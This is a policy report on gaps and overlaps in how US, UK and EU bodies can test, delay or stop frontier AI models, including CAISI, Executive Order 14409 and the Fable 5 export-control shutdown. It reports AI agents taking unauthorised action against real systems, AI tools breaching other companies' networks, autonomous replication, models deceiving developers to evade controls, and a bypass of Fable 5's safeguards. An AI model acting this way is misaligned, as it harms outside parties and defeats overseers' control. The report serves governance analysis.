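# Which institutions are responsible for the major risks of AI: gaps and overlaps in the US, the UK and the EU

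## What does it mean for an AI risk to fall between institutions?

A general-purpose AI model is a single trained system that people can use for many tasks, such as writing software, answering medical questions or planning an experiment. The EU's 2024 AI Act covers models "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability for their time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build them.

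An AI risk falls between institutions when no public body has both the legal power and the practical means to act when acting would help, or when several bodies have the same job and get in each other's way. Most of the bodies that have to deal with these risks, such as communications regulators, cyber defence agencies, health ministries and police forces, have limited jobs that lawmakers defined before general-purpose AI existed. A few bodies are new, including the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests them.

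### Jurisdiction, authority and capacity

A body's jurisdiction is the subject, territory or group of firms it deals with. Its authority is its legal power to require or forbid something. Its capacity is the staff, money, expertise and access it needs to use that authority or to give useful advice. People tend to use "responsible" for all three, so "the cyber agency is responsible for this" can be true in one sense and false in another.

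*Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability* (Sharma and Rozenshtein, 2024) traces a US agency's jurisdiction and authority to the statute by which Congress sets it up. Such a statute can grant strong powers (to write binding rules, decide cases, issue subpoenas, bring lawsuits) but confine them to a narrow field. The paper's example is the Federal Communications Commission, which might have authority over AI in telecommunications but not in health care or finance. By contrast, AI falls clearly within the remit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and companies often adopt its standards, but NIST cannot make them binding or investigate a firm that ignores them.

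An institution can have power over a risk but lack the capacity to use it well. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, can demand to see how a company's AI product handles personal data, but without enough data scientists it may struggle to assess what it gets. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) describes an institution with expertise but without power. AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, was to find out what the most advanced systems can do, but it "is not a regulator". If its testers found a dangerous capability, they would raise it with the developer and the rest of government.

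An institution's authority over a risk can also be uncertain. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, recall that in 2007 the US Supreme Court read the Clean Air Act as covering greenhouse gases. This gave the Environmental Protection Agency a power over vehicle emissions that Congress had arguably never foreseen, and that could overlap with another agency's power over fuel economy. The Court has since overturned the Chevron doctrine, under which judges deferred to agencies' readings of their own statutes. Whether an old law covers a frontier model can therefore remain uncertain until a court decides.

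### The four threat models

A threat model is an account of how harm could come about: who or what causes it, by which steps, and to whom.

Biological uplift is how much more able a person is to cause harm with a pathogen or toxin when using an AI model than when using other available tools. The person has the intent and the materials, and uses the model for knowledge or troubleshooting they lack. Anyone the disease or poison reaches could be a victim.

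In an AI-enabled cyberattack, a criminal group or a state uses a model to find flaws in software, write the code that exploits them, or run the intrusion. The victims are whoever depends on that software, and they may be in many industries and countries.

Autonomous replication is when an AI system copies itself to computers its operator does not control and keeps itself running there. It is one form of loss of control, where people cannot reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Autonomous replication does not require a human attacker, which matters a lot for institutions that exist to catch offenders.

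Persuasion covers the use of AI to deceive or manipulate people into changing what they believe or do. A foreign government might target an electorate this way, or a fraudster might target one lonely person over several months.

The list is close to one the EU already uses. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must always assess four "specified" risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre uses the same four categories. The first two are broader than the corresponding threat models in this report, which cover only biological harm and replication.

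### One cause, many remits

Governments divide their agencies by sector (banking, health), by type of harm (disease, data theft) or by type of offender (spies, terrorists, fraudsters). This works well enough when cause and harm lie in the same field, but a frontier model can underlie systems in all of these fields. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that a model's capabilities take shape in training and pass to every system built on it. No single application reveals them all. A banking supervisor who inspects a bank's chatbot, for example, has no reason to ask whether the underlying model could also help somebody make a toxin.

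In 2024 the UK government conceded that highly capable general-purpose systems "do not currently fit neatly within the remit of any one ...", and that one flaw in one model might cause harm across the whole economy. Existing rules mostly apply to the organisations that deploy AI, which may be badly placed to spot or fix a problem that arose in training. The government's own measures at the time followed the old divisions. A taskforce on defending democracy and the communications regulator Ofcom dealt with election interference, and the National Cyber Security Centre handled secure development. A biological security strategy covered pathogens, and the new AI Safety Institute tested for autonomy.

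Responsibility is also split among private actors. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a "many-hands problem", in which several actors each manage part of a risk. It argues that the EU AI Act assumes regulators can trace a risk to a particular model or system and a particular company, which is harder to do with AI agents.

The same UK document offers a reasonable argument for leaving things roughly as they are. It says that for the large majority of AI systems, regulating uses is more effective than regulating technologies, because the risk depends on where and how people use a system. That seems right for a biased recruitment tool, since the employer can see the results and stop using it. The argument is much less convincing when there is no responsible deployer who can prevent the harm, as when someone uses a chatbot to learn how to culture a pathogen, or when a system has left its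 operator's computers.

Scholars of environmental policy call the underlying difficulty the problem of fit. Young (2002), in *Matching Institutions and Ecosystems*, gives salmon and geese as a clear example. An arrangement for managing them cannot succeed unless it includes every actor with jurisdiction over the migration route, but in practice such arrangements often leave out part of the range. Young traces misfits to four causes: natural fluctuation, abrupt change that nobody can forecast, special interests, and social or technological change. For instance, North Atlantic fishing rules worked well enough until the arrival of trawlers that could stay at sea for long periods.

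Technological change is the obvious parallel for AI. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that four in five of the governing bodies there hold mandates older than general-purpose AI. Young thought misfits were common well beyond environmental problems. But the concept is loosely defined even for those problems, and *Fit, Interplay, and Scale* (Vatn and Vedeld, 2012) calls for further work on how Young defines fit and relates it to neighbouring ideas. Applying the concept to AI adds another difficulty, because biologists can map the route of a salmon run regardless of the law, whereas the extent of "harmful persuasion" depends partly on what lawmakers count as harm.

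### When a body could act, and with what

A public body could step in at four stages: while a company trains a model, when it releases the model, when someone misuses the model or it escapes control, and once harm is under way. The four powers that matter at each stage are demanding information, setting conditions, stopping a release or activity, and responding to an incident. The table gives examples of each power in practice.

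| Stage | Demand information | Set conditions | Stop | Respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Obtain training plans and early test results | Require protection against theft of the model | Halt a training run | Contain a theft, or an agent that breaks out during a test |
| Release | See safety evaluations before launch | Require safeguards or limits on who gets access | Delay or block the launch | Order a fix or a withdrawal |
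| Misuse or escape | Obtain usage records and incident reports | Require companies to monitor for abuse | Cut off a user or shut down servers | Trace the source and warn likely targets |
| Response | Collect facts from companies and victims | Set terms for bringing a service back | Take a model or service offline | Treat the injured, repair systems, inform the public |

Responding is both a stage and a power because incidents can happen before an AI system is released. In July 2026 AISI and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people while testers were still measuring the agents' capabilities.

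Having the power to act at one stage rarely makes up for lacking it at another. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numerical values that make up the trained model), anyone can keep a copy, so a power to stop the release no longer helps. Schwab and colleagues argue more generally that duties on development and duties on deployment cannot straightforwardly replace each other. In the jurisdictions they mapped, prohibitions address what a person does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so enforcement has to wait for harm. Even strong early powers would not remove the need to respond to incidents. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds that governments lack even a common framework for analysing loss-of-control incidents, and that there is no clear consensus on the best warning signs.

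### Four kinds of mismatch

An *orphaned risk* is one that, at some stage, requires at least one of the four powers that no body holds. The missing power is a *gap*. Gaps can exist even where there are many regulators, as in American finance before 2010. Five federal agencies regulated the industry by sector, but some financial firms that were not banks escaped regulation, and no agency was responsible for risks to the system as a whole. Congress then created the Financial Stability Oversight Council to watch for such risks, but left most of the old regulators in place.

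An *overlap* exists when two or more bodies hold the same power over the same risk, with or without a rule on who leads. The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce antitrust law, and Freeman and Rossi record periodic rifts between them over enforcement policy. Their powers overlap only partly, since the Department can pursue criminal penalties, while the Commission tends to seek orders about future conduct. Overlap can also be useful as insurance against one agency's failure, so the term is not meant as a criticism here.

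The trade in endangered species shows the two remaining mismatches. Public authorities have *authority without capacity* when they can restrict the trade but lack the resources to monitor it, which is often the case here and in much of environmental policy. Superficial monitoring misses important changes. Privately funded groups do some of the monitoring instead. One of them, TRAFFIC, works alongside the international agreement on endangered species. It has *capacity without authority* because it can document a shipment but cannot forbid one. Young adds that private monitors always face challenges to their objectivity, so their evidence may carry less weight than an official finding.

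The new AI bodies often have the capacity to evaluate risks but no authority to act on their findings. Almost every evaluation body that Schwab and colleagues identified lacked that authority.

### How responsibility comes to be split

US government agencies normally share responsibility. The average US law delegates authority to almost three executive agencies, according to a 2016 count by Farhang and Yaver cited in *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*. Most joint policymaking among agencies happens without any legal duty to cooperate. Freeman and Rossi object to calling all shared responsibility "redundancy" and sort it into four types.

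- **Overlapping functions.** Congress gives essentially the same task to more than one agency, as in antitrust.
- **Related assignments.** Each agency has its own product, sector or territory within a larger scheme. Fifteen federal agencies had parts in food safety when they wrote. The Food and Drug Administration covered most foods, the Department of Agriculture covered meat and poultry, and others dealt with pesticide residues or deliberate contamination. Congress's audit office concluded in 2008 that oversight was inconsistent and coordination ineffective.
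- **Interacting assignments.** Agencies with different missions must cooperate on certain tasks. Much of the land along the western border belongs to agencies whose main duty is conservation and resource use, and border police have to work on it.
- **Concurrence requirements.** Several agencies must all approve, so that any one can block. A power line across federal land may need permission from numerous regulators and land managers.

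Frontier AI most resembles the food case. Each body can do its own part properly and the whole can still fail because, as Freeman and Rossi put it for severe fragmentation, no single agency has responsibility for the larger whole. The remedy depends on the type of problem. Two antitrust enforcers need an agreement on who takes which case, but such an agreement would do nothing for a risk outside everybody's remit. *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2019) draws a related distinction between whether agencies' authority overlaps and whether they coordinate, and explores the harm done when Congress conflates the two while restructuring regulators.

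Legislators split responsibility between agencies for several reasons. Congressional committees want a share of any new programme for the agencies they oversee. Some members may want several kinds of expertise. Splitting can also be a bargain, which Freeman and Rossi illustrate with a simple model of vehicle emissions standards. In the model, the President, the House and the Senate each want a different balance between protecting the environment and protecting established manufacturers. If they gave the task to either the environmental agency or the transport agency alone, at least one of the three would find the result unacceptable. If they give it to both, the agencies may settle on a standard in between that all three prefer to doing nothing. Much splitting is also accidental, as successive majorities add new duties to old laws.

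Whatever its origin, the arrangement tends to last, because committees and agencies defend their jurisdiction and the groups that benefit from the arrangement defend it too. Young describes similar resistance to change in environmental institutions and adds two reasons for it. Everyone gains from a reform whether or not they helped bring it about, so few people work for it, and those who hold rights under the old rules come to see those rights as part of their identity. Freeman and Rossi's account of motives relies heavily on the US committee system and applies only loosely to the UK and the EU. Their four types apply better there because they describe how tasks relate to one another.

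### Two things that look like mismatch

Mismatch concerns how powers and means are distributed, not how much regulation there is. A country could have very few rules on AI and no mismatch, if one competent body held all four powers and used them sparingly. Counting documents therefore can't establish whether a mismatch exists. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) assessed 684 US federal documents on AI from 2020 to January 2026 and compared them with 272 experts' ratings of how vulnerable each sector is. Finance and health care received less attention than their vulnerability ratings might suggest, and documents seldom mentioned risks from several AI systems interacting. But the collection mixes enacted measures with proposals and typically leaves out general laws that apply to AI without naming it, such as banking law, which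 still applies to banks that use AI. Hung and colleagues therefore warn against reading thin coverage as proof of inadequate governance.

Governments also leave powers unassigned on purpose. A legislature may decide that no official should be able to block the release of a model, perhaps because it fears slowing useful research. The risk is still orphaned under the definition above, which only describes who holds which powers. Whether someone should hold a given power needs a separate argument.

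Some failures are bad decisions by a body that clearly had the job. By Young's account, the officials who ran the international whaling regime regularly set quotas for individual species too high in its early years. They had the power to set lower ones, so redrawing remits would not by itself have saved many whales. Bad judgement is harder to identify when a body has the job but too few people to do it, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether an inspection was missed through carelessness or a lack of inspectors. A rough test is whether a capable and willing official in the same post could lawfully have acted with the staff and information available at the time. If so, the failure was one of judgement; otherwise it was a mismatch.

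## Which US bodies can test, delay or stop a frontier model?

No federal statute gives a US agency standing power to decide whether a frontier model is safe enough to release. Several agencies test models when the developers let them. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law in a way it never had before to force two models offline worldwide for more than two weeks. California and New York have passed laws that require developers to disclose risks and report incidents, but neither state can block a release.

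The table applies the four powers to the bodies that can act on the model itself.

| Body | Demand information | Set conditions | Stop a release | Respond to an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (Commerce Department) | Only by agreement | No | No | Advice only |
| National Security Agency, CISA and Treasury, under the June 2026 order | Only if the developer volunteers | Only by agreement, for example on who gets early access | No | No power over the model |
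| Bureau of Industry and Security (Commerce Department) | Through licence applications | Through licence terms | Foreign access only, on contested legal ground | Can impose a licence requirement overnight |
| Federal Trade Commission | Yes, to protect consumers | Through orders after a violation | Only through a court or a settlement | After harm to consumers |
| California | Yes, under SB 53 | Developers must keep to their own published frameworks | No | Receives reports; can seek fines |
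| New York, from January 2027 | Yes, under the RAISE Act | Much as in California | No | Receives reports; can seek fines |

### CAISI and testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small office inside NIST, the standards agency. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 it was publishing as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. "Super intelligence", or SI, has been the Trump administration's official term for AI since autumn 2026 and does not imply abilities beyond human ones. The office's mandate is close to the 2025 version, with "SI" in place of "AI".

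CAISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024, and according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, both were still in force when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. The agreements cover testing before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently hand over versions with reduced or no safeguards, so testers can measure what a model can do as well as what it refuses to do. An agency could not get comparable access through a legal demand for documents.

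Other agencies lend CAISI their specialists through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which CAISI chairs. As NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* records, it began in November 2024 with these members:

- the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and some cyber defence
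- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)
- the National Institutes of Health

By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part in the TRAINS taskforce. They develop tests together, assess risks jointly and run red-teaming exercises, in which experts try to get harmful results out of a model. The taskforce is sensible because one model can cause many kinds of harm, and nuclear, biological and cyber specialists can all examine the same system. But it only pools the agencies' capacity, and NIST's description of it includes no procedure for what should happen when a model does badly.

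CAISI's mandate is also narrower than the four threat models. It is to lead unclassified evaluations and to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control is not on the list, although "such as" could include it. The mandate covers persuasion only as foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems.

CAISI has little money for this work. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, of which $10 million comes from Congress and the rest is one year's share of a loan from a federal technology fund. The UK's AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Transformer also reports that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their June 2026 models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. These documents may understate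 CAISI's work, since its agreements allow for testing in classified settings, but the difference is what one would expect from the budgets.

Nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to act on CAISI's findings, and more money would not change that. No statute specifically sets out CAISI's responsibilities, so the administration can redirect it at will. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took details of the newest testing agreements off its website without explanation.

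Then in June, officials told CAISI to pause public reports of its model reviews while the administration put a new executive order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June. Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials on 26 June asking them to let CAISI publish as far as possible. He pointed out that its public reports on flaws in Chinese models had helped American businesses avoid them.

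The pause either ended or never fully applied to Chinese models. The office's NIST news page has since carried items on two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, both released after the pause began. In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) cited a joint evaluation by CAISI and AISI of a third Chinese model, Kimi K3, while demanding that the Commerce Department justify having blocked CAISI's reports. CAISI still tells outsiders little about the American models it tests under its agreements.

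### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which prompted the pause, set up a second testing process in which CAISI has no named role. President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, and the White House published its full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Most of the order concerns cyber defence, including a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Section 3 deals with frontier models.

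It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department, acting through NIST. A model that reaches a certain threshold in this test becomes a "covered frontier model".

The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials, but the wording leaves some doubt about what the director determines. Budd's letter treats the threshold as a joint decision of the three agencies, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) concludes that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The second reading seems more natural, and it would make the NSA the most powerful body in the process.

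The three bodies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model in development is "covered". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The two sides can choose these partners together, and the release to them may come before the public launch. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. Trump withdrew that draft hours before a planned signing ceremony in May because he feared it would slow American firms competing with China, according to Just Security's comparison of the two versions.

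The final version also added a clause under which nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing an AI model. The clause prevents officials from citing section 3 as their authority for such a requirement, but it does not ban licensing, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

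The test measures only cyber capability. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at guiding a novice through the production of a toxin would fall below the threshold. CAISI might find the problem under its own agreements, but that finding would not trigger anything in section 3. The process also excludes persuasion. A cyber test might incidentally pick up some of the skills that an AI system would need to copy itself onto other computers, but it isn't designed to measure whether a system would try.

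### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework at the start of August, roughly on time. Rozen (2026) reported this for Reuters on 3 August in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The official who confirmed it did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report results. The White House invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to a meeting about the tests the next day.

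According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework explicitly does not restrict open models (those whose weights anyone can download) once their developers have released them. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which gives it no leverage over Chinese developers. Before the framework was final, Transformer relayed reports that CAISI would have a "crucial" part in it, so the office may be more involved than the text of the order suggests.

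Axios also reported that the White House had no plans to publish the document. It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and on 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*). Conner wrote that outsiders could not establish which models the document covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a good deal to the UK, because AISI depends on American companies for access to the models it tests.

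The secrecy has drawn opposition. The advocacy group Protect Democracy criticised the testing framework, and a coalition of groups from left and right asked the White House to publish it. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, covered a lawsuit against federal agencies in early September. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the White House previewed the framework to large companies and mostly left out open-source developers. Small developers that may later cross the threshold cannot prepare for the test because they do not know what it measures.

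### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order

The US government has forced a frontier model off the market only once, and it used neither CAISI nor the new executive order to do so. The model was Anthropic's Fable 5, launched for general use on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and it had safeguards meant to stop people from using that ability for attacks.

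On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national anywhere could have access to either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government said it feared that the intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia could use the models for cyberattacks, according to the Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). The immediate cause was a report that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Cyber Security News (2026), a trade site, traces the concern to Amazon executives and NSA reviewers. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) mentions only a tip from another company.

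Anthropic disputed that the discovery was serious. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as a narrow technique that essentially involved asking the model to read software and fix its flaws. The company said it had seen the technique find only minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It added that US government testers, AISI and private organisations had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, and that none had found a method that broadly defeated them. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and it based its account on the evidence the government had chosen to share. But the letter gave no specifics, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the order was proportionate.

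The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs US controls on exports with both civilian and military uses. It can use an "is informed" letter to notify a single company, in private, that it now needs a licence for a certain transaction. According to Just Security, BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. BIS does not have to issue a public rule first, so it can act within hours.

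The letter to Anthropic cited two provisions. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented and identifies three weak points:

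- Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology.
- BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that giving customers remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. A bill before Congress would give the Bureau power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think it lacks that power now.
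- The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, yet the letter covered every foreign person in the world.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that handing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if there is a "release" of the technology. Fable users get answers to their prompts but never see the weights or the source code. The government's best argument that access is still a release is probably that it allows distillation, in which a rival puts huge numbers of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. Access could then amount to a slow transfer of the technology. According to the essay, this argument is doubtful because export rules exempt compiled software from this kind of control, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the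 source code from it. A laborious route to the technology has therefore not counted as a release before.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which may have made the case moot and left the legal question open for the next model.

The decision was formally Lutnick's, but Transformer describes it as the outcome of a struggle for influence among people close to the president. They included the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Lutnick apparently had less influence than his title suggests. Politico, whose reporting Transformer cites, named seven officials who weighed in on the first response, and none of them worked for CAISI.

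CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Fall also held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, after the order had gone out. In Transformer's judgement, the evaluations had little effect on what happened, but that judgement rests on anonymous accounts, and CAISI's private advice could have mattered more than reporters could see. Nothing in the public record links the order to a CAISI finding, even though CAISI and BIS belong to the same department.

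On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, which let some American operators of critical infrastructure use it. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Bessent and Wiles had meanwhile pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic to restore access. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew all the controls, citing the Bureau's new assessment of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored access on 1 July (Bove, 2026).

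In return, according to DW, the company agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. The government thus obtained a flow of information and conditions on future models, neither of which any statute gave it directly.

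OpenAI had a similar but milder experience, with no letter or licence requirement needed. On 26 June it confirmed that it would initially release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of government-vetted organisations. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, attributes this to pressure from the administration. OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default.

Export control has large gaps as a way to stop a dangerous model. It led to a worldwide shutdown only because Anthropic could not tell its foreign customers from its American ones. A company that verified nationality could have kept serving Americans, including any with bad intentions. Export law also does nothing about a model that misbehaves on its developer's own computers, and it does little about weights that anyone can already download, because the rules exempt widely disseminated software. Still,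 the episode showed that the government can get a hosted model switched off in an evening.

### Other federal powers

Most of the other laws available to the administration were less suitable. The Harvard Law Review essay considers the president's emergency economic powers, under which the Treasury already bans some cloud services to Russia. But the underlying statute protects "informational materials", a term that arguably covers a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. Commerce can also act against technology that foreign adversaries supply, under supply-chain rules that date from a 2019 executive order. These rules target imports, so they would suit a Chinese model sold in the United States better than an American model sold abroad.

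The Defense Department can designate a company a "supply chain risk". It did this to Anthropic in February 2026, after the company refused to drop contract terms that restricted the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to the Brennan Center, a federal judge found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. Even a lawful designation would only discourage government bodies and contractors from buying a model. Federal purchasing can also provide gentler leverage. CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, evaluate AI that federal offices want to buy.

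The Defense Production Act comes closest to covering the training stage. It lets the president direct private industry for national defence and collect information from companies. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used it to make developers report very large training runs, how they protected their model weights and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress must periodically renew most of the act, but while it is in force a president could restore the reporting duty without new legislation. Using the act to forbid a release would be much harder to justify, because its main purpose is to get industry to produce things.

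The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to answer detailed questions, and in September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies about chatbots that act as companions. It can also bring cases over unfair or deceptive practices, for example against a developer that advertised safeguards it did not have. In a few privacy settlements, starting with the photo app Everalbum in 2021, the FTC has required companies to delete algorithms they had built with improperly obtained data. Such a requirement can remove a model from use, but it depends on a violation of consumer law, so the FTC might have no grounds to act against a developer that was honest about a dangerous model.

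None of these laws was written to halt a training run, and none gives a federal body a clear way to do so. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block any attempt to require permits without a plausible basis in statute, so the administration would have to find such a basis or ask Congress for one.

### California and New York

States have begun to regulate frontier models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, and a report with each new frontier model. They must also send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally.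 California therefore gets some information about models not yet on the market, which no federal agency can currently require developers to provide.

The act counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits serious crimes such as cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. This definition covers three of the four threat models at least partly, but not persuasion.

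Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An AI agent's break-in to another company's network could therefore go unreported if nobody was hurt.

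California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, although developers decide what to promise. The emergency office, better known for its work on wildfires and earthquakes, will need AI expertise to make good use of what it receives. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still treats the law as a work in progress a year after it passed, and argues that how California carries it out will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

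New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have been the country's clearest power to block a release. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that provision and signed a law much closer to California's. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

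Federal pre-emption, the principle that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, could block both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration has also asked Congress to act on a seven-part legislative plan. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* points out that five of the parts would create new federal measures, on matters such as child safety and fraud. The plan would also leave states their authority over child protection, consumer fraud and their own use of AI. The paper describes the plan's main deregulatory part as narrow, applying to the development of frontier AI, which both state laws regulate.

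By summer 2026, Congress had not agreed on whether to pre-empt state AI laws. A discussion draft called the Great American AI Act combined pre-emption with new federal duties, but Transformer reported that its pre-emption clause was too broad for most Democrats, which left it almost no chance of passing in that Congress. The companies' complaint that 50 states could write 50 different rules is fair in principle, but it is weaker for now because New York copied much of California's law. If Congress removed the state duties without replacing them, frontier developers would have far fewer legal obligations to tell any US authority what their models can do.

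### Is voluntary testing enough?

The administration argues that cooperation gets results faster and does less damage than regulation. In the order, it promises not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" and presents work with industry as the way to harden the country's computer systems. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) also links innovation to the protection of critical infrastructure and America's lead in AI. RANE's analysis lends the administration's case some support by warning that the June restrictions could slow American developers and help their Chinese rivals sell competing models.

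CAISI's record provides evidence for the cooperative approach. Five leading developers signed agreements that no law required, and gave the government unreleased models with the safeguards removed. Companies that feared a formal refusal might share much less, or argue over every request. There are also good reasons for some secrecy. Tech Policy Press, which criticizes the framework, accepts that parts of a cyber test should stay classified, but proposes a public screen alongside it so that developers at least know whether they are under review.

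Critics mainly reply that the system is not really voluntary. Conner and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both call it licensing in practice. In theory, a developer may release a model over the government's objections when the 30 days run out. But the Brennan Center argues that, after what happened to Fable 5, every developer knows it could face legal and financial retaliation for doing so. The order does not settle who has the final say if the testers and the company disagree, or what happens if the tests are unfinished. The Brennan Center also doubts that the testing bodies can do the job, because CISA has had deep staff cuts and the Treasury lacks relevant expertise beyond banking.

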